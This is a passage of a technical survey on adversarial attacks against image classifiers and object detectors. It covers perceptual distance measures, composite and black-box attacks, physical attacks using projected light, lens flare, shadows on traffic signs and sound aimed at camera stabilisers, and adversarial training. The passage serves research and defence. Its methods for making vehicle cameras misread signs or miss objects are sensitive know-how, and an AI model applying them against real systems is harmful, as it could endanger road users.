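Researchers can compute an Lp norm of the difference image for any operation, but the norm can exaggerate or understate the change. A blur that softens one sharp edge has a large L∞ norm but can have a small L2 norm, because it barely alters the smooth areas that fill most photographs. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), it is well known that blur causes a large perceptual change but a small L2 change.

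Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed SSIM on the assumption that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene. The score for each window is the product of its brightness, contrast and structure terms:

SSIM = [2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)] · [2σσ′ / (σ² + σ′²)] · [c / (σσ′)]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the original window, μ′ and σ′ are those of the altered window, and c is the covariance between the two windows. In practice, each term has a small constant in its numerator and denominator to prevent division by zero. The table shows four changes to the row (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8), with the row treated as one window and the constants left out.

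| Change | Result | L∞ | L2 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten by 0.1 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Add noise of ±0.1 | (0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0.7) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Blur with (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | (0.2, 0.35, 0.65, 0.8) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Move the edge by one pixel | (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Changes with nearly equal L2 distances can have very different SSIM scores. Wang's slides *Image Quality Assessment* show this with five altered versions of a real photograph. All five have almost the same mean squared error, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 15 on the 0–255 scale, but their SSIM scores range from 0.67 to 0.99.

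SSIM is least reliable for displacement. It gives the moved edge by far the worst score, although a viewer might not notice the difference. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for cases where positions are uncertain. Comparing operations at equal SSIM therefore gives flow fields and rotations too small a budget.

SSIM can also rank additive noise attacks differently from people. For *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images*, Clements and Lao (2022) asked 86 people to rate images from four such attacks from 1 (best) to 5. On ImageNet, an attack that used SSIM to decide where to put the noise had a lower average SSIM than one based on clusters of pixel values (0.961 against 0.969), but people rated it better (1.67 against 1.94). On CIFAR-10, SSIM and people ranked all four attacks in the same order.

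### Learned perceptual distance

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, compares what a neural network computes from two images instead of comparing their pixels. Both images go through a network trained to classify photographs. At each of several layers, the network produces a list of features for every position in the image. LPIPS scales these lists to a standard length, subtracts one image's features from the other's, and weights the differences by how much they matter to people. *A survey on facial image deblurring* (2023) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

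d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(p) − f′ₗ(p))‖²

where fₗ(p) and f′ₗ(p) are the features at layer l and position p, Nₗ is the number of positions, and wₗ holds one weight per feature, which ⊙ multiplies in. Identical images have a distance of zero.

The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements on 64×64-pixel patches. In most trials, people saw a patch with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts and warping, alone and in pairs. Features from classification networks matched people's choices far better than SSIM did, even without the learned weights.

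LPIPS has a weakness with blur. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) compared metrics with people's quality scores for whole images. On Gaussian blur, the unweighted features of the AlexNet network matched the scores slightly better than LPIPS did. The paper also found that LPIPS had room for improvement on unfamiliar distortions.

LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker who searches for an image that fools a classifier while keeping LPIPS low may find changes that people notice but that barely affect LPIPS. Random distortions don't create this problem. Checking the attack's result with a second measure reduces the risk.

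### Human judgement and trained models

Asking people how similar two images look avoids the errors of a formula, but their answers depend on which aspect they attend to. Zhang and colleagues point out that a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. They therefore ran a second test, which showed people two patches for one second each and asked whether the patches were the same. This question has a correct answer, but it suits only an attacker who must avoid detection. A ten-degree rotation fails the test, although everyone can still see what the photograph shows. People are also too slow to take part in the search. At about three seconds per judgement, checking 100 rounds of PGD would take five minutes per image.

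Kang and colleagues avoid perception altogether and measure size by the damage to networks that have trained against the attack. For attack A at size ε, they adversarially train several networks on A, each at a different size, and record the best accuracy that any of them keeps. They then choose six sizes for every attack so that these accuracies resemble those for L∞ noise. A model's score against the attack is

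100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the best trained accuracies)

For example, if the trained networks keep 80%, 60% and 40% accuracy at three sizes and the model under test keeps 60%, 30% and 0%, its score is 50.

Testing an attack at several sizes prevents researchers from assuming that a network that resists small perturbations also resists large ones. Kang and colleagues tested a network trained on L2 noise against Elastic, an attack that warps the image with a smoothed flow field. The network seemed to resist the attack well at small sizes, but its robustness disappeared at large sizes.

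This calibration measures how difficult perturbations are for networks, not how visible they are to people. It also assigns larger sizes to attacks that search poorly, because trained networks keep high accuracy against an attack that often misses the worst perturbation. Rotation would be especially prone to this, because gradient search often misses the most harmful angles, as Engstrom and colleagues found. An attacker who used a grid search would then have a far larger budget than intended.

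### Noise and displacement at similar perceptual distance

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, used both LPIPS and SSIM to compare attacks. Their framework treats each operation as a layer with its own parameters and limits. The layers can add noise, rotate or shift the image, or apply a flow field. The image passes through the layers in turn, and PGD adjusts all the parameters together.

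They prove that noise and flow together can produce images that neither can alone, as Laidlaw and Feizi did for noise and recolouring. The image needs one pixel that is similar to its neighbours and another that differs strongly from one of its own neighbours. For example, in a row of pixels with values (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8), if noise is limited to 0.03 and flow to half a pixel, noise can raise the first pixel to 0.23 and flow can raise the second to 0.5. Noise alone cannot raise the second pixel that far, and flow alone cannot change the first because its neighbour has the same value.

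The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network trained on the combined attack. Jordan and colleagues multiplied LPIPS by 1,000 and the SSIM loss (1 − SSIM) by 100.

| Noise limit | Flow limit in pixels | Accuracy (%) | LPIPS | SSIM loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 | 36.1 | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3 | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | 22.8 | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 4/255 | 0.8 | 28.2 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
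| 2/255 | 1.6 | 22.0 | 3.45 | 2.57 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding a flow of up to 0.4 pixels to the full noise budget lowered accuracy by 13 points and brought the images slightly closer to the originals by both measures. A looser budget can bring images closer if a small displacement reduces the noise the attacker needs. The strongest attack in the table, with both limits at their highest, had a larger perceptual distance than noise alone.

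Jordan and colleagues also removed the limits and searched for the smallest LPIPS distance at which a noise-trained network failed. Combining noise and flow reduced this distance by 32% compared with noise alone. The SSIM loss also fell, by 36%, so the improvement did not come only from the search exploiting an error in LPIPS. However, no people judged these images, and both measures may be inaccurate for small displacements.

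### One flow field and one noise array for every image

*Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* combines noise and flow in a universal attack called GUAP. A generator network produces one flow field and one noise array, and the attacker applies the flow to each image and then adds the noise. GUAP limits the noise to ε under L∞ and the flow to τ under a variant of total variation.

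The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images on which each attack fooled the network. The first row is for the original universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Attack | ε | τ | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original universal noise | 0.04 | – | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| GUAP, noise only | 0.04 | 0 | 97.1 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 90.6 |
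| GUAP, less noise with flow | 0.03 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| GUAP, full noise with flow | 0.04 | 0.1 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

Most of the improvement over the original attack came from a better way of computing the noise. Flow added 1 to 7 percentage points at the same noise limit. On CIFAR-10, it added about 5 points for VGG-19 and about 1 point for each of two other networks. More usefully, flow can replace some of the noise, since the attack with flow and ε = 0.03 did better on all four networks than noise alone with ε = 0.04.

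Flow also reduced the number of images needed to compute the attack. Against GoogLeNet, the version that combined flow with less noise fooled the network on about 80% of images after using 1,000 training images, while noise alone needed 4,000 for a similar rate. Perturbations transferred unevenly between networks. One computed on VGG-19 fooled the other three networks on about 93% of images, but one computed on GoogLeNet fooled the other networks on only 32% to 58%.

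### Why order matters

The order of a maximum and a blur can change the result. A maximum with a pattern that is 0.6 at the second pixel and black elsewhere turns (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) into (0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8). A blur with (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) then spreads the bright mark to its neighbours, giving (0.30, 0.55, 0.75, 0.80). In the reverse order, the blur gives (0.2, 0.35, 0.65, 0.8) and the maximum then gives (0.20, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80), so the mark stays sharp.

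For a linear model with gradient (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1), maximum then blur raises the loss by 0.165, and blur then maximum raises it by 0.150. If the gradient at the first pixel were −0.5, spreading the mark would weaken the attack, and the increases would be 0.065 and 0.150 respectively. The better order therefore depends on the image and the model. Order makes no difference for some pairs of operations. Changing contrast and brightness before a blur gives the same result as changing them afterwards, apart from the effects of clipping, because the kernel's weights sum to one.

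Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, measured how the order of operations affects attacks on an ImageNet network trained against noise. Changing contrast and then adding noise succeeded on 58.2% of images, compared with 48.8% in the reverse order. Adding noise last also raised the success rate for hue, saturation, rotation and brightness, by 3 to 8 percentage points.

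Jordan and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of order. The difference probably comes from how the two groups search for perturbations. Hsiung and colleagues optimise one operation at a time, so they can fit noise added last to the altered image, but they cannot fit earlier noise to a change in contrast that follows it. Jordan and colleagues adjust all the parameters together, so they can fit the noise to a later displacement.

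### Searching over the order

Six operations can be applied in 720 orders, too many to try them all on every image. The composite adversarial attack of Hsiung and colleagues uses gradients to search these orders. It keeps a table of weights with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each operation, and every row and column sums to one.

1. Apply the operations in the current order. For each one, run PGD on its parameter within its own limits.
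2. If the model still gives the right answer, build a blended image. At each position, apply every operation separately and average the results using that row's weights.
3. Compute how the loss on the blended image changes with each weight, and raise the weights that increase it.
4. Rescale the rows and columns until they sum to one again, using the Sinkhorn iteration.
5. Read a new order from the largest weights and repeat, for up to five rounds.

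With a maximum and a blur, the first blended step might be half of each. If giving the maximum more weight in that step raises the loss, its weight grows until the attack applies the maximum first. The blended image only guides the search, and the attack always applies the operations in a definite order.

On CIFAR-10, a noise-trained ResNet-50 kept 31.5% accuracy against five operations (hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation) in random order, and 21.3% when the attack searched for the order. Adding noise as a sixth operation lowered these figures to 10.8% and 3.7%. Hsiung and colleagues also tried adjusting all parameters together in a given order, as Jordan and colleagues do, but this was generally less effective than adjusting them one at a time.

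Grid search works well for rotation and translation, but it takes much more computation when several operations are combined. Trying ten settings for each of five operations produces 100,000 images for just one order of applying them. In a comparison by Hsiung and colleagues, their gradient search succeeded more often than a grid search and needed much less computation.

### How budgets add up

Each operation in the composite attack has its own limit, but no joint limit applies to the total change. On CIFAR-10, brightness may change by up to 0.2, contrast by 30%, saturation by 30%, rotation by ten degrees and noise by 8/255, while hue may take any value. A pixel of 0.5 can rise to 0.7 through brightness, then to 0.91 through contrast and to 0.94 through noise, a total change fourteen times the noise limit. If contrast comes before brightness, the pixel reaches only 0.88, so the order of operations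 also affects the total.

Accuracy falls as operations accumulate. A noise-trained ImageNet network classified 62.4% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 38.1% under the hue attack, 33.9% with saturation added, 14.4% with rotation and brightness also added, 9.0% with contrast added to those, and 2.8% with noise added as well. The last figures come from a much more permissive threat model than any single attack, so they don't show that the combination is more harmful at equal visibility.

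Real attackers can combine operations, so a ranking based on noise alone can mislead someone choosing a model. Hsiung and colleagues tested the ten best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's L∞ list and found a correlation below 0.4 between the models' ranks under AutoAttack and their ranks under composite attacks.

### Filters without gradients

An attacker who sees only confidence scores can still choose where to apply an operation. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, train an agent to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to good outcomes. Their attack, RLAB, divides the image into patches of 2×2 pixels and works as follows:

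1. Measure how much the filter, such as noise or blur, lowers the true label's probability in each patch.
2. Let the agent decide how many of the most sensitive patches to distort, up to eight, and from how many earlier patches to remove distortion.
3. Reward the agent for moving probability away from the true label, divided by the increase in L2 size.
4. Repeat until the model makes a mistake, then remove any distortion that the attack doesn't need.

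The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an undefended ResNet-50. Every filter succeeded on all of them.

| Filter | Average queries | Average L2 size | Largest L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 166 | 2.48 | 4.74 |
| Gaussian blur | 201 | 5.33 | 9.30 |
| Brightness | 266 | 3.93 | 6.94 |
| Dead pixels | 75 | 13.58 | 21.16 |

The paper elsewhere reports an average of 178 queries for the same noise setting. The counts may also not be comparable with those of other attacks. Sarkar and colleagues use 3,500 as the limit on both queries and steps, which suggests that they count one query per step. But testing all 12,544 patches of a 224×224 image separately would take far more model evaluations.

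The 100% success rates can't be used to rank the filters, because the attack continued until it succeeded and the final perturbation sizes differed. Blur needed about twice the L2 size of noise. The average for blur is above the standard ImageNet budget of 3.0, and the average for noise is below it. But L2 tends to understate how visible blur is, so these sizes don't show which attack a person would notice first.

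RLAB's agent also blurs tiny patches, sometimes repeatedly, and leaves others sharp, unlike the blur from a lens or a moving camera. This gives it much of the freedom it would have if it could choose a separate blur kernel for every pixel. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker without gradients can fool an undefended network with local blur, but not that a single lens blur or camera movement would succeed on every photograph.

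The advantage of noise over blur depends on the filter settings. Sarkar and colleagues reported their main results for a noise variance of 0.005. With a variance of 0.001, noise had an average L2 size of 5.31, about the same as blur, but needed 621 queries, three times as many as blur.

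## Producing the perturbations in front of a camera

The attacks compared so far end with an image file that the attacker has edited. An attacker standing beside a road cannot edit the file. They can change the light in the scene, or disturb the camera while it takes the picture, and the camera then produces the file:

x' = C(s; θ)

Here s is the scene, θ stands for the settings of the attacker's equipment, such as the colours a projector shows, and C is the whole capture process, including the lens, the sensor and the camera's software.

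Working in front of the camera changes the threat model. Physics now limits θ, because a projector has a maximum brightness and cannot emit negative light. The attacker usually cannot see the resulting image, so they must predict C, for example from measurements on a camera of the same model. C also varies with distance, angle and daylight, so attackers often maximise the average loss over many randomly varied conditions, a technique called expectation over transformation. A setting that works from only one exact position has a low average loss.

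The visibility of a perturbation also matters differently here, because bystanders see the scene rather than the image file, and an automated system may process the images without anyone looking at them.

Much of the evidence still comes from simulations in which researchers applied a model of C to stored images. The physical results below come from photographs taken with a real camera.

### Light, exposure and saturation

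A camera sensor adds up the light that reaches each point from every source. Like a pointwise maximum, projected light can therefore only brighten a pixel, up to the highest value the sensor can record.

Exposure control complicates this. Many cameras shorten the exposure or narrow the aperture when more light arrives, which darkens the whole picture. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, measured this effect and modelled it, in slightly simplified notation, as

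y = γ · (x + a), with γ = E / (E + P)

where x is the original pixel value, a is the projected light as the camera would record it without adjusting its exposure, E is the ambient light and P is the projector's light at the camera.

Suppose P equals E, so γ is 1/2. A bright pixel of 0.8 that receives no projected light falls to 0.4. A dark pixel of 0.2 that receives 0.6 also ends at 0.4, so the contrast between them disappears. An attacker who can only add light can therefore darken parts of the final image, but cannot choose the darkening pixel by pixel.

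### Patterns inside the lens

Man and colleagues aimed a projector at a camera and used lens flare so that the projector didn't have to be directly in front of the object, where it would block the view. A little of the light that enters a lens bounces between its glass elements and lands on the sensor as faint patches called ghosts, away from the image of the light source. When the source is a projector, a ghost can carry a coloured pattern, which the attacker tries to place over the object's image.

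The pattern is coarse. In the tests, it had 32×32 blocks at one metre but only 2×2 at five metres, where the attacker had 12 numbers to choose.

Man and colleagues first shrank a picture of the desired traffic sign to this size and projected it, without using any knowledge of the classifier. At one metre, the network classified a blank background as the intended sign in 41% of attempts, and one sign as another in 33%. When they simulated this attack by adding the shrunken picture to stored images, the rates were 98% and 95%. At five metres, the physical attack created a sign in 10% of attempts and never changed one sign into another.

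Their stronger attack has full access to the classifier and optimises the colour of every block. It passes each candidate pattern through the capture model, including random variation in the projected colours, and averages the classifier's scores over several trials. The search must also avoid negative light, so Man and colleagues added a penalty that treats the two directions unequally. With their settings, and leaving out a constant factor, it amounts to

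R(Δ) = e^(−8Δ) + 4e^(2Δ) − 5

where Δ is the value of one colour in one block. The penalty is zero at Δ = 0. It is about 5.9 at Δ = 0.5 and about 51 at Δ = −0.5, so a negative value costs almost nine times as much as a positive value of the same size. The smaller cost on positive values keeps down the power that the projector needs. A penalty doesn't strictly forbid negative values, but it makes them unattractive to the search.

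In simulation, this attack created the chosen sign every time at every distance. In the laboratory, its success rate fell only slightly with distance. Changing a real sign was harder, partly because the original sign was still visible behind the pattern and partly because the two never lined up perfectly.

Outdoors, Man and colleagues put the camera on the bonnet of a car near an intersection and the projector on the kerb about four metres away. The attack changed the sign as intended in 51% of attempts at dusk and 42.9% at night, but never at noon, when sunlight overwhelmed the projector. Changing a stop sign into any of three particular signs always worked at dusk and at night. The researchers used the laboratory capture model without adjusting it, which partly explains why the outdoor rates were about 30% lower than those indoors.

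The physical tests included two other cameras. On one with a simpler lens, attempts to create a sign succeeded 75% of the time at one metre and 12.5% at four, again without a new capture model. The other, a home security camera, filmed six photographs on a monitor, and every pattern caused at least one wrong answer.

In simulated attacks on ImageNet photographs, patterns with more blocks were more successful. A single colour over the whole picture caused an error in 50% of untargeted attempts, and a 3×3 pattern caused one in every attempt. Targeted attacks, which try to force a chosen class, nearly always succeeded with 15×15 blocks, but their success rate dropped sharply at 10×10 and below. An attacker with few parameters may therefore be able to cause errors but not choose which ones.

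Man and colleagues propose several countermeasures, none of which they tested:

- A lens hood blocks stray light but narrows the camera's view, which is a serious drawback on a vehicle.
- Software could look for ghosts that contain suspicious patterns. Natural ghosts are common, however, and an attacker could optimise a pattern to escape the software.
- A vehicle could compare what it sees with a map of known signs, though a map does not help with unexpected obstacles.
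- Additional cameras, lidar or radar would force the attacker to deceive several sensors at once.

They consider existing defences against adversarial examples poorly suited to this attack, because most assume a small perturbation and projected light need not be small. A practical weakness of the attack is that the ghost must cover the object almost completely. If the camera is moving, an attacker who cannot track it accurately will affect only occasional frames.

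### Light on the object itself

The projector can also illuminate the object instead of the lens. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, call their version OPAD. They model each pixel of the camera's image as

g = V · M(f) + b

The input f contains the red, green and blue values sent to the projector. The curve M converts these to brightness, since doubling an input value does not double the light. The 3×3 matrix V describes how a spot on the object reflects the light and how the camera mixes the colours. The offset b accounts for the background light. V and b differ from pixel to pixel because the same projected pattern looks different on blue wool than on white china.

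The attacker first uses a projector to light the object evenly at a medium level, f₀. This alone does not change most classifiers' predictions. The attacker then raises or lowers the projector's values around f₀, so the perturbation can make the object darker as well as brighter than it was under even lighting.

The range of pixel values an attacker can reach depends on the surface material. Suppose M is a straight line and a grey pixel has a background value of 0.2. If the projector at full power adds 0.5, even lighting at half power gives 0.45, and the attacker can reach any value from 0.20 to 0.70. On a dark surface where full power adds only 0.04, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.24.

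Gnanasambandam and colleagues build this limit into an ordinary attack such as PGD:

1. Take one step of the attack on the predicted camera image.
2. Use the inverse of the model to find the projector input that would produce the result.
3. Clip that input to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Run the model forwards to get the nearest achievable image, and repeat.

Without steps 2 to 4, the attack asked for colours that the projector could not produce on the object.

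All of the main tests were physical. Gnanasambandam and colleagues lit a cardigan, a teddy bear, a basketball and a mug, and tested each with four target classes, two networks and two kinds of pixel budget. The network gave the target class in 31 of 64 cases. The attack succeeded in all 16 cases with the cardigan, but in only eight with the basketball, four with the mug and three with the teddy bear. The choice of network mattered far less, with 17 successes in 32 cases on VGG-16 and 14 in 32 on ResNet-50. Shiny surfaces and strongly saturated colours are harder to attack because adding light gives the attacker little control over the recorded colour.

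The pixel-by-pixel model improved the results. On a book with 15 target classes, OPAD succeeded ten times, while an earlier method with one colour correction for the whole scene succeeded three times. OPAD also made a network classify a real metal stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack still worked when the camera's position changed by 30 degrees, but it failed when the sign was small in the picture or too many pixels saturated.

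Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that such an attack cannot be made unnoticeable in general, because it has to be strong enough to overcome losses in the projector and on the surface. They suggest, but did not test, using the same physics for defence, either by arranging the lighting so that an object's important features are already close to saturation or by constantly projecting known patterns onto the object.

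### Changing viewpoints

A later projector attack, SPAA, replaced the explicit formula with a neural network that learns how projected patterns look to the camera. Its patterns resemble faint noise and are much harder to see. But the network learns the scene from a single fixed viewpoint, so the patterns become less reliable when the camera moves.

Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, addressed this with a three-dimensional model of the scene. The model consists of many small, flat, semi-transparent patches, each with a position, a direction and reflective properties. Han and colleagues fit it to photographs taken from 18 viewpoints under different projected patterns. It can predict how any new pattern would look from any of those viewpoints.

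The attack searches for one pattern that fools three classifiers from all 18 viewpoints. In each of 30 rounds, it averages the loss over the viewpoints, then changes the pattern to make the classifiers more wrong or the light less visible, depending on how confident the classifiers are and how large the visible change has become.

In the final, physical tests, Han and colleagues photographed the projected patterns in each of five scenes from 20 viewpoints that they had not used to compute the patterns. The table gives the average success rate in percent. CAPAA, like *VIPA*, uses one pattern for all three classifiers, while SPAA could use a different pattern for each.

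| Method | Any wrong answer | Chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.3 | 7.2 |
| CAPAA | 56.9 | 18.8 |
| VIPA | 74.9 | 32.0 |

The attacked pictures had an average structural similarity of about 0.97 to the unattacked ones, slightly above SPAA's, so the higher success did not come from brighter patterns.

The untargeted figures may be somewhat too high for all three methods. Han and colleagues treat a classifier's most common label across the original views as the true one, so a new viewpoint that changes the label even without an attack would count as a success. This affects the targeted figures much less.

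A second experiment isolated the effect of computing the pattern for several views. On three newly built scenes, a pattern computed for a single view succeeded from 50.7% of new views, while one computed for all 18 views succeeded from 90.9%. For targeted attacks, the rates were 10.2% and 51.5%. The same method did considerably better on these scenes than on the original five, so success depends heavily on what the projector illuminates.

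The camera may move, but the object and the projector must stay still. Even a slight shift of the object can misalign the pattern and force the attacker to start again. Preparing for one scene took about 15 minutes of training and 30 to 45 minutes of optimisation. The scene model failed on dark surfaces and leafy plants, and none of the methods could make the classifiers label a teddy bear as sunscreen. *VIPA* therefore describes a threat to cameras that watch a fixed place more than to cars that pass unfamiliar objects. Han and colleagues do not propose a defence.

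### Shadows on traffic signs

A shadow removes light, so the attacker needs no projector. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, model it as a multiplication. They convert the image to LAB, a way of representing colour that separates lightness (L) from two values for hue, and apply

L' = k · L

inside a triangle on the sign. The hue values stay the same. To check this simplification, they compared the shaded and lit areas of 400 photographs. Lightness in the shade was on average 0.43 times its value in the light, while the two hue values were 0.99 and 0.90 times theirs.

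Light can only brighten a pixel, as a maximum does, and shadow can only darken it, as a minimum does, but the formulas differ. The table shows what each operation does to a dark and a bright grey pixel.

| Change | Pixel of 0.2 | Pixel of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum with 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Light that adds 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Minimum with 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Shadow that halves each value | 0.1 | 0.4 |

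A shadow preserves the relative contrast inside it, so the lettering on a sign remains readable, whereas a minimum turns everything brighter than the pattern into one flat grey.

The attacker searches over only six numbers, the coordinates of the triangle's three corners. Gradients are of little use because each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it. Zhong and colleagues instead used particle swarm optimisation, which starts with a group of candidate triangles and repeatedly moves each one towards the best position it has found and the best the group has found. The search needs only the classifier's confidence scores.

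In simulation, they attacked every sufficiently bright image in two test sets of traffic signs. With a shadow of average strength, the attack caused errors on 98.23% of the US signs and 90.47% of the German ones, after an average of about 91 and 127 queries respectively. With the faint shadow of k = 0.70, the rates fell to 72.7% and 66.7%. Shadows with nine corners raised the success rate at average strength to more than 97% on both sets, but they look less natural and are harder to cast.

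For the physical tests, Zhong and colleagues computed a triangular shadow that worked under varied brightness, perspective, blur and shadow strength. They then ran the search again to make the classifier output the same wrong class as consistently as possible. They used cardboard to shade one US 25 mph speed limit sign outdoors in daylight, and filmed it while moving towards it. The classifier was wrong in all 220 frames and classified the sign as 35 mph in 95.91% of them, so a majority vote over the frames would not have corrected the mistake.

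The test used one sign in one video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it shows that an error can persist but not how often a shadow would cause one. The researchers also marked the sign's position in each frame by hand, whereas a car would have to find it. They filmed four more speed-limit signs for 100 frames each in a dark stairwell lit by a torch. The classifier was wrong in 95% to 100% of the frames, and its most common wrong answer appeared in 71% to 93%.

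A shadow attack needs one strong light source, because weak or scattered light makes shadows too faint. The sun's movement also limits how long the attack works. When Zhong and colleagues simulated a fixed piece of cardboard and eight German signs, the errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. They also could not make the classifier give a wrong answer chosen in advance.

As a countermeasure, they retrained both networks on images with randomly placed shadows, because searching for the worst shadow for every training image would have taken too long. In simulation, this lowered the attack's success rate from about 98% to 59% on the US signs and from 90% to 74% on the German ones. It also raised the average number of queries to about 850 and 465, respectively, and reduced accuracy on unaltered signs by less than 0.1 percentage points.

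### Sound that makes a still camera blur

Image stabilisers correct for shaking hands and rough roads. A motion sensor measures how the camera moves, and the stabiliser shifts the lens or image sensor the opposite way, or corrects the picture in software. Many of these motion sensors contain a tiny mass that moves when the camera accelerates or turns.

Sound can also move this mass if its frequency is close to the mass's natural frequency. The sensor then registers movement although the camera is still. The stabiliser compensates for this false movement, which blurs the picture.

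Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, turned this effect into an attack on object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They model the blurred image as an average over the exposure:

B(i, j) = average over k of X(i + uₖ, j + vₖ)

Here X is the sharp image, and (uₖ, vₖ) is the displacement of the picture at moment k. Every moment has equal weight, as in the simplest motion-blur kernels. False sideways or vertical movement smears the whole picture equally. False movement towards the scene smears it along lines through the centre, and false rotation smears it along arcs. Both smear the edges more than the middle.

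The attacker chooses only four numbers, three for acceleration in different directions and one for rotation. Ji and colleagues assume that the attacker owns a camera of the same model and sees the detector's confidence scores, but knows nothing else about the detector. Their search statistically estimates how the scores depend on the four numbers and uses the estimate to choose the next blur to try.

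The simulated tests covered 400 road photographs and five detectors, including one from Baidu's Apollo driving system. The physical tests used a smartphone with a stabiliser to photograph four typical road scenes from a moving vehicle, then passed the pictures to detectors. The table gives average success in percent.

| Goal | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100 | 98.3 |
| Create an object that is not there | 87.9 | 43.7 |
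| Make one object look like another | 95.1 | 43.1 |

Hiding an object is the easiest goal because blur removes the detail a detector uses to recognise it. In the simulated results for creating and altering objects, an attack counts as a success if the detector outputs any class from an accepted group, such as the classes that matter to a driver. Part of the gap between the columns could therefore come from how strictly each test defined success.

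When the attacker had to create an object of a particular class, simulated success averaged 17% to 46%, depending on the detector and the photographs. Success rates were 57.5% to 90.5% for a car but 0.5% to 16.5% for a stop sign. This fits the earlier argument that blur can only rearrange and weaken what is already in the picture. A blurred patch of road may look like a car, but it rarely contains anything that blur could turn into a red octagon with white letters.

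Ji and colleagues' physical hiding result is notable because equal weights nearly halved the success of Guo and colleagues' motion-blur attack. However, Ji and colleagues attacked detectors, which miss an object once their confidence drops below a threshold, whereas Guo and colleagues had to make a classifier score another class higher than the correct one.

A camera could use this principle to check its motion sensor. If the sensor registers a strong movement but the background, apart from the blur, stays in place from one frame to the next, the sensor is probably wrong.

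### Cameras without a stabiliser

Sound can also shake the camera itself. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) tested a webcam without a stabiliser. They suspect that its light autofocus lens, which can slide back and forth, makes it sensitive to vibration.

The experiment was entirely physical. The webcam, fixed rigidly to a loudspeaker, filmed a monitor that showed 100 everyday photographs, one at a time. It recorded each photograph for three seconds while a steady tone played, for comparison with video recorded in silence. The object detector YOLO11 then searched the frames.

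Most tones had little effect. In two narrow bands of pitch, probably where parts of the camera resonate, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and the average confidence by more than 7%. In individual examples, the detector missed bowls and a cup, and labelled part of a road as a person. The study defines the detection rate as the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. An object that produces no detection is not counted, so the figure may understate the number of missed objects.

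This is much weaker than the effect on stabilised cameras, and nobody searched for the tone that would do the most damage to a particular photograph. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues chose low-pitched sound because it travels farther and bends around obstacles. But they attached the camera to the loudspeaker, so the experiment does not show that the attack works at a distance. They tested only one camera model.

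They attribute part of the weakness to a lack of damping and call for new camera designs in critical security applications, but they tested no countermeasures. They also state that adversarial training and input filtering are ineffective because the distortion arises before the image exists. That timing does not by itself make these defenses ineffective, since a network receives only the finished image. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, training on blurred images made a network more robust to motion blur.

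## Training and purification as defences

A defender can train a network to classify altered images correctly, or try to undo the alteration before the image reaches the network. Researchers developed both defences mainly for additive noise, so it is unclear how well they protect against other operations.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights w to lower the loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker can produce:

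minimise over w: the average over all images of [ max over θ in Ω of L(w; T(x; θ), y) ]

The expression in brackets is the attacker's search from earlier sections. Training alternates between this inner search and an outer update:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run an attack, such as ten rounds of PGD, on each image.
3. Keep the altered images fixed and compute how the loss changes with each weight.
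4. Change the weights slightly to lower the loss, and continue with the next batch.

The attack has to run again for every batch, because each update changes which perturbations do the most harm. With ten steps of PGD, each image needs about eleven backward passes instead of one.

Adversarial training works with any operation whose parameters an attacker can search, but the network learns to resist only the perturbations that the search finds during training. For example, gradient search often misses the most harmful rotations, so training with it often leaves them out.

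### Does robustness to noise carry over?

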